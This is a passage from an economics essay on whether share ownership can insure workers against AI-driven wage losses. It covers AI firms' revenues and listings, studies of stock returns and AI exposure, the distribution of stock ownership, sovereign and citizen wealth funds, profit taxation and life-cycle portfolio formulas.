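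Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The commitments may be easy to meet if revenue keeps growing quickly, but they could become a serious burden if it stalls. Xinhua reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target.

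Companies outside technology have seen no financial payoff from AI yet, according to Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, cited in TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). This matters to index investors because those companies make up about half of the index, and because their continued spending on AI supports profits throughout the AI supply chain. Electricity took decades to raise factory productivity, so the lack of a payoff from AI after four years doesn't show that none will come.

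Individual users have probably gained more than they have paid. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans would need to be paid an average of about $98 to give up generative AI for a month, or about $97 billion a year across 82 million users. They estimated that developers' American revenue from these tools was about $7 billion in 2024, so users received most of the value.

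That comparison fits Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the benefit, but it is already out of date because developers' revenue has multiplied since 2024. It also leaves out what businesses gain, and people may not know how much they would miss a tool they have just started using.

### Who could own the developers

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Anthropic therefore sold only about 5% of the company. Without the new money, it was worth about $1.4 trillion before the public could buy shares, though some of that was cash that private investors had put in.

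Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). These shares were worth at most $16 billion, or about 1% of the company. People who received shares at the offer price of $83 had gained 17% by the end of the first day, when the stock closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). But trading had opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), so anyone who bought at the opening price was down about 13% by the close.

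The listing price depends almost entirely on future profits. To earn 5% a year on $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would need $75 billion in annual profit, which is more than its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate.

Index investors owned a small part of Anthropic before it listed, through Amazon and Alphabet, which had both invested in it. Alphabet's stake was about 14% in early 2025. If later investment had not diluted it, that stake would have been worth about $210 billion at the listing price. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The value of such stakes belongs to the listed company's shareholders, so the gains from the developers' growth did not all go to people who could buy private shares.

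OpenAI is still private and is preparing for a possible listing in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Other developers are already part of listed companies. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Meta builds its own models, and xAI is part of SpaceX. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Some index funds add newly listed companies later than others. Under the rules in force at the start of 2026, the S&P 500 normally admitted a company only after a year of trading. The company also had to have made a profit both in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined, and at least a tenth of its shares had to be available for the public to trade. Anthropic's $23.3 billion loss would count against the company under the profit test until a year of newer results replaced it. Index providers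 can change or waive such rules, and some broader indexes admit very large companies much sooner.

Most large indexes also weight companies by the shares that the public can trade, rather than all their shares. Anthropic's newly sold shares were worth about $95 billion at the first day's close, or around 0.15% of the S&P 500's total value. If an index fund bought only in that proportion, its value would barely change if Anthropic's share price doubled or halved. The fund would buy more shares as founders, employees and early backers became free to sell, at the market price by then.

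### How share prices responded to news about AI

If investors expect AI to replace workers, companies whose workers are easiest to replace should become more valuable. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) tested this by estimating how many tasks at each listed American company generative AI could do. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies returned 5% more than shares in the least exposed. The gain was larger for companies with a lot of data. Later changes in hiring and profits suggested that these companies were using AI in place of workers.

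This gain is relative to other companies, so it doesn't show whether the whole market rose on the news. The S&P 500 fell about 2% over those two weeks, mostly for unrelated reasons.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, looked at AI use instead of jobs. They used records of 380 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process, from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. They measured each company's exposure by how strongly its share price moved with the growth of AI use. Between January 2024 and April 2026, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.60% a week more than shares in the least exposed fifth, which compounds to about 37% a year.

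The gap was still 0.35% a week after controlling for returns on semiconductor companies, so it did not come only from a rise in chipmakers' shares. It was 0.34% a week excluding weeks in which a leading developer released a new model.

The gap of 37% a year is too large to be an ordinary reward for risk. Much of it probably came from investors repeatedly raising their expectations of AI. The result also fits poorly with Chen's idea that people accept low returns on AI shares because the shares act as insurance, although growing demand for that insurance could raise share prices for a while. Borri and colleagues warn that the sample covers only an early, fast-moving period and that OpenRouter's customers include unusually many developers. Outside the United States the gap was much smaller, at 0.10% a week in developed markets and close to zero in emerging ones.

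#### Shares that rise where hiring slows

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), a later paper by Borri, the same two co-authors and Anton Cheremukhin, comes closer to testing whether shares protect workers. It studies AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software. The four economists measured how each company's shares moved with weekly growth in the use of agents, then compared this with 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies.

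Companies whose shares did better when agent use grew later advertised fewer jobs. A company one standard deviation more exposed than average by this measure had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over six months and 3.2% over nine. The six-month gap was 4.7% after September 2025, when Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent, Claude Code, and there was no significant gap before then. The fall was concentrated in junior jobs, and advertised wages did not decline.

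These shares are somewhat like a hedge for someone looking for an entry-level job, because the companies whose shares rise tend to hire fewer people afterwards. But the method removes the whole market's movement before measuring each company's exposure, so it can't show whether an index fund gains when AI reduces hiring. Each exposure is also imprecise because it comes from only about 26 weeks of returns. And a company that advertises fewer jobs may not be employing fewer people or paying them less.

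#### Listed companies that lost

AI has also made some listed companies much less valuable. Chegg, which sells homework help, lost almost half its value in one day in May 2023 after it said ChatGPT was reducing its number of new customers, and it has since lost most of the rest. *AI and the Economy* (2026) groups Chegg with translation agencies, transcription services and market researchers as companies whose products AI now supplies directly.

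By early 2026 investors were worrying about much larger companies. A study by Green, Li and Papanikolaou, cited by Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, found that companies whose products are easy to deliver digitally underperformed when Anthropic launched plug-ins for Cowork, its AI assistant for office work. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined 31 companies around an event on 24 February and found that those maintaining old computer systems for clients underperformed the others by about 2.6 percentage points over three days. With so few companies, this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

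The consultancy Prometeia tracked how S&P 500 companies' shares reacted to major AI news and added 13 events between May 2025 and February 2026 to its earlier data. Investors had shifted from expecting a boom to fearing disruption, according to FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*.

An index investor's returns depend partly on who receives the profits these companies lose. If Microsoft takes business from a smaller software company, an index fund owns both, and the gain may offset the loss. But in February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still private, so the fund bore the fall in software companies' shares while founders, employees and private investors received much of the matching gain. Gârleanu and colleagues' model predicts this result when new firms displace old ones. The fund doesn't recover its loss by buying Anthropic's shares at the listing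 price.

### What the spending implies about profits

The five companies spent $381 billion on equipment in 2025. As an illustration, if that equipment lasts five years and investors require a 10% return, it has to earn about $100 billion a year after running costs such as electricity. Once the equipment from the spending forecast for 2026 and 2027 is also in use, the total rises to about $590 billion a year. If the companies would have spent $155 billion of each year's total even without AI, the AI equipment has to earn about $465 billion a year.

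By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $118 billion a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the cloud companies also earn money from AI through advertising and their own software. Wachter and Wachter write that these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending.

Their model works backwards from the spending to what companies must believe about AI's productivity. A company keeps buying equipment until one more dollar of it earns just enough to cover the required return and the equipment's loss of value:

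α × (productivity / capital)^(1−α) = required return + depreciation

Here α is the share of the AI sector's output that goes to owners of capital. If capital grows and productivity doesn't, the left side shrinks and the last dollar of investment loses money. With α at one third and 2.7 times as much capital, each extra dollar would earn only about half as much. Companies would build that much only if they expected productivity to rise about 2.7-fold too. Wachter and Wachter obtain the figure of 2.7 from the investment projected through 2027. In the model, the sector's output and its owners' income would eventually rise by the same multiple.

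Heavy spending could also be a bet on something that hasn't happened yet. Under the same equation, again with α at one third, a 50% chance of a 2.7-fold jump next year would raise the capital companies want today by about 78%. A company might also build data centres to avoid losing existing customers to a rival, in which case its spending would reflect the profit it fears losing rather than any extra profit it hopes to make.

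The companies might be wrong, as Britain's railway promoters were in the 1840s. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* points out that today's builders are unusually large and profitable. Their size and profits make a wave of bankruptcies less likely than in earlier booms, but also let these companies keep overinvesting for longer before anyone forces them to stop.

Wachter and Wachter assume that, after the first jump, there is a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two further years. There is a one-in-four chance of neither jump happening, and the same chance of both. According to their summary, AI would add 5 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030 in the lowest case and 58 in the highest, although the highest figure in their introduction is about 40. They infer from share prices that the chance of another jump after 2030 is about 4%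 a year.

#### Why shares would pay more on average

In the model, the equity premium rises by about three percentage points and the safe interest rate by about half a point. Shareholders earn more on average because they bear more risk. Their shares pay off most when an AI boom has already made them rich and an extra dollar is worth little to them, so they will hold them only if the average return is high.

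A simplified calculation shows how this can produce a premium of roughly three points. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year of a boom that doubles share prices and raises the typical investor's consumption by 50%. The boom adds 4 points to the average yearly return (4% of 100%). With the paper's risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar during the boom is worth about 30 cents (1.5^(−3)) to that investor. The 4 points are therefore worth 1.2 points, and the remaining 2.8 are compensation for risk.

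Shareholders receive this reward only if a boom arrives. In the simplified calculation, shares return 1.2 percentage points less in years without a boom than they would if booms were impossible, because their price already includes the chance of one. If that chance is 4% a year, there is a 44% chance of going twenty years without a boom.

Chen's model gives the opposite result because its typical household becomes poorer when AI succeeds, whereas the typical investor in Wachter and Wachter's model needs no protection from a boom.

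A worker who expects to lose pay in a boom could get an unusually good deal on protection against that loss if most other investors expect to gain. In the example above, other investors value a dollar in the boom at 30 cents. A worker whose consumption would fall by a quarter values it at 0.75^(−3), or about $2.37. This worker could make money on the protection on average, whereas ordinary insurance costs its buyers money on average. But Wachter and Wachter assume that wages adjust smoothly and don't model workers who lose their jobs. The deal also depends on listed companies, rather than new private ones, receiving the boom's profits.

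### Strong growth with modest returns

Vanguard, one of the largest providers of index funds, argued in *AI exuberance: Economic upside, stock market downside* (2025) that AI could raise American economic growth to about 3% a year. Yet it expected American shares to return only around 4–5% a year before inflation over the next five to ten years. Its main reasons were that share prices already reflected high expectations of technology companies' profits and that investors tend to underestimate how much profit new competitors will take from today's leaders.

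Earnings can grow fast while shareholders earn modest returns. Suppose dividends and net buybacks provide 2.5% a year and earnings per share grow 6% a year, but the price investors pay for each dollar of earnings falls 4% a year. By the return identity, the total return is about 4.5% a year. After ten years, shares would cost about a third less relative to earnings, but they would still be more expensive by that measure than they were for much of the twentieth century.

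Other forecasters expect somewhat more. In November 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast a return of about 6.5% a year from the S&P 500 over ten years. The case for higher returns is that today's technology leaders have earned large profits for a long time, so high share prices may be justified. AI could also raise the share of income that goes to profits. Nvidia's results support this possibility, but Slok's finding about companies outside technology is evidence against it.

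One year of results can't settle the disagreement. The S&P 500 rose about 7% between the end of 2025 and 4 December 2026, more than the yearly average Vanguard forecast, but it had been far higher in October. Safe investments have also become more attractive. Ten-year American government bonds yielded 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua, so a saver who still believed Vanguard's forecast would expect shares to do no better than bonds.

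That seems to contradict Wachter and Wachter's larger equity premium, but both could be right. Their average includes a small chance of enormous gains, while Vanguard describes a more ordinary decade. If there is a 4% chance each year that shares double, most savers will go ten years without seeing it.

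## Who owns shares and how ownership could be widened

Rising profits protect only workers who own part of the companies that earn them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, measures ownership in two ways. Every three years, it asks thousands of families what they own and owe for its Survey of Consumer Finances. It also combines the survey with national totals to estimate each group's wealth every quarter, and publishes the results as the Distributional Financial Accounts.

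### American households

*Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that 56% of families in the 2025 survey owned some stock, including stock in funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% owned shares in individual companies directly. Among these families, the median direct holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300, so a few very large portfolios contain most of the money.

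In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the median holding among families that owned any stock was $52,000, including funds and retirement accounts. But 44% of American families owned none, so the middle family of all families, ranked by holdings, was only about a tenth of the way up among the owners. Its holding was probably no more than a few thousand dollars.

The table shows how unequal ownership was in the second quarter of 2026. The wealth figures and the richest 1%'s share of stock are from Beren (2026), *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, and the rest from Liverance (2026), *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American*.

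| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all household wealth | Share of stock held outside pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 11% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Retirement accounts make ownership only a little more equal. Liverance calculates from the 2025 survey that including them lowers the richest tenth's share from 88% to about 82%.

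The figures for stock outside pensions probably overstate how concentrated listed shares are, because the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* also include shares in private corporations, such as founders' stakes. The bottom half's share is also uncertain. An earlier release, the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), put it at 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026. The fall to 0.6% in the second quarter more likely reflects the new survey data than poorer families selling half their shares in three months.

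American households' stock was worth $67.77 trillion at the end of 2025, a record 33% of their total wealth, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Divided equally, that would be about $198,000 for every person in the country, but most people own very little stock.

### Pensions and foreign owners

Many people own shares only through a pension, and the type of pension determines whether they gain when share prices rise. In a defined-contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), the worker owns an account and receives whatever its investments earn. These plans became the main form of retirement saving for private-sector workers between 1992 and 2022, according to the Employee Benefit Research Institute.

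A defined-benefit plan instead promises a set income, usually based on salary and years of service. The plan may own a lot of stock, but a retired teacher with a pension of $2,000 a month receives $2,000 whether the stock doubles or halves. The employer, or the taxpayer in the case of public employees, keeps the gain or makes up the loss.

Defined-benefit pensions are spread far more evenly than shares. In the first quarter of 2026, the top 0.1% of households held 1.6% of the promised benefits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), and the next 0.9% held 5.0%, according to a companion series. The richest 1% therefore held under 7% of these pensions but about half of the stock. Plan members would receive no extra income from an AI boom, so treating the plans' shares as their property would misleadingly make ownership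 look much more equal.

Foreigners owned 18% of American shares, worth $19.9 trillion, in June 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury. If American companies cut wages and kept the savings as profit, nearly a fifth of the gain would go abroad. Americans also own foreign shares, so they would receive some of the profits foreign companies made in the same way.

### Do the workers most at risk own the least?

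Older people hold much of the wealth. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that families headed by someone aged 75 or over were the wealthiest age group in the Fed's 2025 survey, while the youngest families had become poorer since 2022. These figures include homes and other assets, but stock gains were a main reason older families' wealth grew. Most people over 75 don't earn wages, so many of the shares that could insure workers against wage losses from AI belong to people who don't need that insurance.

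Ownership also rises steeply with income. In 2022 about a third of families in the bottom half by income owned any stock, compared with about 95% in the top tenth. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) gives a median holding of $12,600 for the bottom half, which must cover only families that owned stock, since most had none. Between 2022 and 2025 the median wealth of the lowest-earning fifth fell 6% after inflation, while that of the highest-earning tenth rose 31%, according to *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (International Business Times, 2026).

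But the workers whose jobs AI can most easily do tend to be higher earners. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2023 that Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI earned an average of $33 an hour, compared with $20 in the least exposed. Lawyers, accountants and programmers probably own more stock than cleaners and cooks, whose jobs still require physical work.

In 2026, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre combined a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI with a measure, based partly on savings, of how well its workers could cope with losing their jobs. Of the roughly 37 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, about 26 million were better able to cope than the typical worker. About 6 million workers had high exposure and little ability to cope, most of them women in clerical and administrative work.

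On average, then, the workers most exposed to AI do not own the fewest shares. Clerical workers are an exception, as are people starting their careers, who may go on to earn well but have not had time to save. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues found that the drop in job advertisements linked to AI agents was concentrated in junior jobs. A 24-year-old programmer could therefore be among the most exposed workers in the country and own almost no shares. If robots become able to do manual work, manual workers, who own the fewest shares, will become exposed too.

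### Germany, Sweden and Norway

Only about 12 million people in Germany, around 17% of those aged 14 and over, owned shares or share funds in 2024, according to Deutsches Aktieninstitut, which represents listed companies and investors. Germans rely heavily on a state pension that pays today's pensioners out of today's wages. If AI reduced total wages, pension contributions would fall too, and the government would have to find the money elsewhere. American Social Security also depends on wages and has the same weakness.

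Sweden makes almost every worker a shareholder. An amount equal to 2.5% of pensionable pay goes into an individual account, and the worker chooses the funds. People who make no choice get a state-run fund that holds mostly shares from around the world. The money is invested every year at market prices. Someone who earned the equivalent of $40,000 a year for forty years would put in $1,000 a year and, at a real return of 4%, retire with about $95,000. But after five years the account would hold about $5,400, and the owner couldn't withdraw it until their sixties, so it would be of little help to a young worker who lost their job to AI.

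Norway's government owns shares on its citizens' behalf. Its oil fund was worth about $2.1 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $375,000 for each Norwegian, and about 70% of it was in shares. It owned around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Under the country's spending rule, the government should on average spend about 3% of the fund a year, or about $11,000 per person. The money pays for part of the national budget instead of going directly to citizens, so a displaced worker benefits through unemployment pay, healthcare and lower taxes.

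The fund is enormous, but like an ordinary shareholder it buys listed shares at market prices. It does not invest in private companies, except a few that are about to list. Its size alone therefore does not give the public access to restricted equity, and it missed most of Anthropic's growth before the listing.

Norway's experience also shows how hard it is to keep politics out of a public fund. The fund's ethical rules exclude companies that, for example, make tobacco or contribute to serious human rights abuses. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, partly because ministers feared that the fund might have to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. Without those shares, the fund would have been a poor hedge against AI.

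### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays residents directly from a state investment fund. Its constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other income from oil and minerals to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which buys shares, bonds, property and stakes in private companies. The fund is worth more than $80 billion, or about $110,000 per resident. Each year the state can spend about 5% of the fund's average value, or roughly $5,500 per resident. In 2025 each eligible resident, including children, received a dividend of $1,000, and most of the remaining spending went to public services in a state with no income tax.

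One objection to such payments is that people might stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend had not reduced total employment, though it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. But the payments were small, and an income large enough to replace a wage might well have a bigger effect. That would matter less in an economy where AI did most of the work.

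Alaskans have no legal right to the fund's income. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a state budget shortfall, the governor cut the dividend to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have paid, even though the fund itself was intact. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature decides the amount, as it does for other spending. This is a serious risk for someone who hopes to live on the dividend after losing a job, because a recession could lead the state to cut it when they need it most.

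### Accounts for children

An account in someone's own name is harder for a government to take back. The American tax law of July 2025 created Trump accounts, into which the government deposits $1,000 for every citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into low-cost index funds of American shares, bought at the market price, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before the year they turn 18. With about 3.6 million births a year, the deposits cost the government about $3.6 billion a year.

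The sums are small. At a real return of 4% a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,000 in 18 years. If the owner then withdrew 4% a year, the account would provide about $80 a year. If the owner instead left the money invested until age 60, it would grow to about $10,500. The first accounts mature in 2043, so they do not help people who are working now.

Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year, which could make ownership more unequal. Again assuming a 4% annual return, a child whose parents paid in the maximum every year would have about $130,000 at 18, while one whose parents paid in nothing would have $2,000. Larger government deposits for poorer children would narrow the gap. Connecticut, for example, invests $3,200 for each baby whose birth is covered by its health programme for low-income families.

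Britain's earlier scheme, the Child Trust Fund, gave at least £250 to most children born between September 2002 and January 2011. A new government ended the payments to save money. Children who already had accounts kept them, but children born later got nothing. This supports the view that individual property is safer than a yearly dividend. Hundreds of thousands of young adults have never claimed their accounts, which hold about £2,000 on average. Paying the money out automatically would avoid that problem.

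### Public stakes in AI companies

Two leading AI developers have suggested that the public could own part of the industry. In October 2025, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments could consider if AI disrupts the economy quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Neither company specified the price the public would pay for its stake, although that price would largely determine how much the public gained.

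A government that pays $100 for shares worth $100 has not made its citizens any richer. They gain only if the shares later do better than the money would have done elsewhere. Suppose an American fund bought 10% of every company in the S&P 500 in December 2026, when they were together worth about $65 trillion:

cost = 10% × $65 trillion = $6.5 trillion

cost per person = $6.5 trillion / 342 million ≈ $19,000

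yearly payment per person = 4% × $19,000 = $760

If the government borrowed the money at 5%, about what ten-year bonds then yielded, interest would come to $950 a year per person, more than the payment. The fund would need a total return above 5% to make a profit. If American shares returned the 4–5% that Vanguard forecast, it would break even or lose a little. The case for borrowing is better if the purpose is insurance, because the shares might pay far more in the years when many workers lose their wages. But taxpayers would still owe the interest if both the shares and the economy did badly.

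Replacing wages would take a far larger fund. Paying everyone $10,000 a year at the same 4% would require $85 trillion, more than all the companies in the S&P 500 are worth. A stake in AI developers alone would pay much less. Ten percent of Anthropic was worth $150 billion at its listing price, or about $440 per American. That would pay each person under $20 a year. These payments could become much larger if AI did most of the economy's work, but investors had already priced some of that possibility into the shares.

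#### Shares at a discount, or for nothing

Governments can buy shares below the market price when a company wants something from them. In August 2025 the American government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel at a discount, paying with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to the company as grants. The stake cost about $26 per American, and residents receive no payments from it. A government could similarly ask AI developers for discounted shares in return for land, electricity or public data.

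The public could also receive shares for free. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2021 that large companies should give shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a fund for all adults. At December 2026 prices, the S&P 500 companies would give shares worth about $1.6 trillion a year, or $6,000 for each adult.

That estimate is too high because share prices would fall as soon as investors expected the levy. The levy would dilute existing shareholders by 2.5% a year. Suppose companies pay out 2.5% of their value in dividends and buybacks. If investors still required the same return and growth did not change, the return identity implies that the payout yield would have to rise to 5%, so prices would have to halve. The levy would then raise about $3,000 per adult a year. Retirement accounts would also lose half their value, so a worker with a large 401(k) could end up worse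 off, while a worker with no shares would clearly gain.

Investors might also invest less if they expected the government to take a growing stake in every successful company. Supporters can reply that most of the profits they have in mind would come from scarce positions, such as owning a leading model, and that people would still build such models for less profit. That is plausible for very large profits, but a levy on market value also falls on companies that earn only a normal return.

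Owning shares also gives the government a conflict of interest. If it depended on AI companies' profits to pay citizens, it might hesitate to enforce safety or competition rules that reduced those profits. The government would have less reason to favour particular firms if its fund held a small, non-voting stake in every company, though it would still gain from higher profits overall. Giving the shares to individuals would end the government's ownership but could leave millions of voters with the same interest in high profits.

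### Taxing profits instead

Governments already receive part of companies' profits through tax, and under some tax rules this works almost exactly like owning shares. Suppose the tax rate is 21% and a company can deduct the full cost of a $100 machine immediately. The deduction saves the company $21 in tax, so the government has in effect paid for 21% of the machine. If the machine brings in $110 a year later, the government collects $23.10 and the owners, who put in $79, keep $86.90, so both earn 10%. If it brings in $1,000, the government collects $210 and the owners keep $790, so both get back ten times what they put in.

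The government has therefore bought a stake at cost, before anyone knew how successful the investment would be. It also gets a stake in private companies and in companies that do not exist yet, which the investors in Gârleanu and colleagues' model want but cannot buy. For a country whose companies lead in AI, this is a strong argument for taxing profits instead of buying shares.

The argument depends on the government being able to collect the tax. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, notes that the 2025 tax law cut business taxes by more than $100 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP, partly by making the immediate deduction permanent for most assets. As the example above implies, the deduction itself need not reduce the government's share of exceptional profits. The larger danger to that share comes from multinational companies moving profits to low-tax countries. The group finds that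 this has increasingly eroded the tax base.

Taxing shareholders personally would miss most American stock, because only 27% of it was in taxable accounts in 2022, down from 79% in 1965 (Rosenthal and Mucciolo, 2024, *Who's Left to Tax*). Foreigners, retirement accounts and other tax-exempt owners held most of the rest. A tax on corporate profits reaches all these owners, so it also falls partly on workers' pensions.

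Taxes can also pay for transfers to the people who need them. The hypothetical fund above would pay out $260 billion a year, which is $760 for each American or $26,000 for each of 10 million displaced workers. But someone would have to decide who qualified, including whether to count the many people who would keep their jobs but earn less because AI had made their skills less valuable. A payment to everyone avoids these disputes but gives each recipient much less.

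Supporters of wider ownership worry that if companies no longer need workers' labour, those workers may lose the political influence to defend such transfers. Property might be more secure, since courts and constitutions protect it. Alaska's dividend shows that a public fund gives residents little of this protection unless they have a legal right to the payments. A government determined to stop transfers could also tax individual accounts. Assets held in people's own names are probably somewhat safer, though the difference is hard to measure.

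Taxes are a weaker substitute for share ownership in countries without leading AI companies. Germany can tax what American developers earn from their German operations, but it has little claim on the rest of their profits unless Germans own shares. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and invests much of the proceeds in foreign shares, which gives its citizens a claim on AI companies that their government could hardly tax.

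## How much lost pay a share portfolio could replace

A share portfolio does little for a displaced worker unless it is large compared with the pay they lose. Economists who study household investment treat future pay as an asset and call its present value human capital. Workers cannot sell this asset, because no court would force someone to work for whoever bought their future wages. They can only adjust for its risks through how they use their savings.

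### The rule for dividing savings

Steady future pay resembles a bond, since it arrives every year whatever the stock market does. A worker with many years of steady pay ahead in effect holds a large safe asset, and can put more of their savings into shares. A worker whose pay tends to rise and fall with share prices already carries some of the market's risk and should hold fewer shares.

Choi, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Practical Finance*, put this into a formula that fits in a spreadsheet:

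share of savings in equities = a × (1 + H/W) − β × H/W

Here H is the present value of future pay and W is savings. The last term measures how pay moves with the market. If a 10% rise in share prices tends to come with a permanent 2% rise in pay, β is 0.2. The letter a stands for the fraction that someone with no future pay should hold in shares. It equals the expected extra return on shares divided by γσ², where γ is the investor's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of share returns. The worker should hold no shares if the formula gives less than zero, and only shares if it gives more than 100%.

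Choi and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old with $1 million in savings, who expects to earn $100,000 a year through age 66 and then receive a pension of $40,000 a year. They discount the pay at about 10% a year because it is risky and the pension at about 3%, which makes H about $925,000. With fairly strong risk aversion (γ = 7) and an expected extra return of just under four percentage points, a is 15.5%. If pay is unrelated to share prices, this worker should hold 15.5% × 1.925, or 30%, of their savings in shares. That would fall to 11% if β were 0.2, and rise to 48% if β were −0.2, meaning that pay tended to fall when shares rose.

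The formula is a good approximation of the exact solution. Across 5,103 combinations of assumptions in which pay is unrelated to share prices, using the formula instead of the exact solution was equivalent to losing 0.06% of lifetime spending. Following the popular advice to hold a percentage of 100 minus your age in shares was equivalent to losing 2%.

For young workers, the answer depends almost entirely on β. Munk (2020), in *A Mean-Variance Benchmark for Household Portfolios over the Life Cycle*, estimates that at 25, the median American worker's future pay is worth 55 times their savings. With that ratio and the same a, the formula gives a portfolio entirely in shares if β is below about 0.14 and one with no shares if β is above about 0.16, a difference too small for any study to measure.

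### How pay has moved with share prices

Pay growth and share returns are only weakly linked from one year to the next. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that the correlation between the average American household's pay growth and share returns from 1980 to 2020 was practically zero (0.007). For the economy as a whole, the result depends on which quarters are compared. Munk finds a correlation of 0.29 between share returns and growth in American income per head since 1980 when annual growth is measured from first quarter to first quarter, but −0.03 when it is measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter.

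The averages also hide differences between workers. Steven Davis and Paul Willen estimated in 2000 that the correlation ranged from −0.25 to 0.3 depending on sex, age and education, and was generally higher for people with more education. Shares have therefore historically been a worse hedge for educated workers, who hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI, than for people who left school early.

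Pay and share prices could still move together over decades. *The International Diversification Puzzle Is Worse Than You Think* (Baxter and Jermann, 1997) found that yearly growth in pay was not closely related to yearly growth in capital income, but that the returns on human and physical capital were very highly correlated in all four rich countries studied. The return on human capital includes changes in the value of all future pay, so it can follow the market even when this year's pay does not. These estimates imply that workers should bet against their own country's shares to hedge their pay.

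Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2007), in *Portfolio Choice over the Life-Cycle*, reached a similar conclusion for young people. In their model, total pay and dividends can drift apart for years, but the gap closes at about 15% a year. A 60-year-old will probably retire before a fall in dividends has much effect on pay, whereas a 20-year-old has a whole career in which pay can follow dividends down. Benzoni and Chyruk (2009), in *Investing over the life cycle with long-run labor income risk*, describe the young worker's future pay as "stock-like" and the older worker's as "bond-like". Young workers should therefore hold no shares, and shareholdings should peak six or seven years before retirement.

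According to the San Francisco Fed's *Lifecycle Investment Decisions and Labor Income Risk*, the result holds for an equity premium from 4% to 6% a year, but it is sensitive to how much the worker dislikes risk. If risk aversion (γ) is 3 instead of 5, the young worker should invest heavily in shares. The evidence for the long-run link is also thin. Benzoni and colleagues find the link in data from 1929 to 2004, but they can't confirm it from the post-war years alone. They note that if the gap closed at only 5% a year, sixty years of data would amount to about three independent observations.

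Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008), in *The Returns on Human Capital*, reach the opposite conclusion: good news for American financial assets tends to be bad news for the value of future pay. They can't observe that value, so they infer it from the part of consumption growth that news about pay and financial returns does not explain. Bretscher, Julliard and Rosa (2015), in *Human capital and international portfolio diversification*, attribute Baxter and Jermann's result largely to the statistical assumption that countries share no economic shocks or long-run trends, an assumption the data contradict. They also note that most earlier studies did not report how uncertain their estimates were, which helps explain why the estimated correlations range from strongly negative to almost 1.

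#### Why displacement could reverse the sign

Whether pay and profits move together depends on what causes the change. A recession or a general rise in productivity moves them in the same direction, but a shift of income from workers to owners moves them in opposite directions, as when a union wins an unexpected raise and the employer's share price falls. Bretscher and colleagues calculate that if the variance of such shifts were only 6–11% of the variance of output, a country's own shares would become the best available hedge for its workers' pay.

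Displacement by AI would be a shift of this kind, potentially much larger than any in the data. Benzoni and colleagues assume that pay and dividends return to a stable ratio, because otherwise labour's share of income would drift towards zero or one, which they consider implausible. But a labour share close to zero is a real possibility if machines can do nearly all work. The advice that young workers hold no shares depends on pay eventually catching up with dividends, so it would not apply to a young worker who expects labour's share to fall that far.

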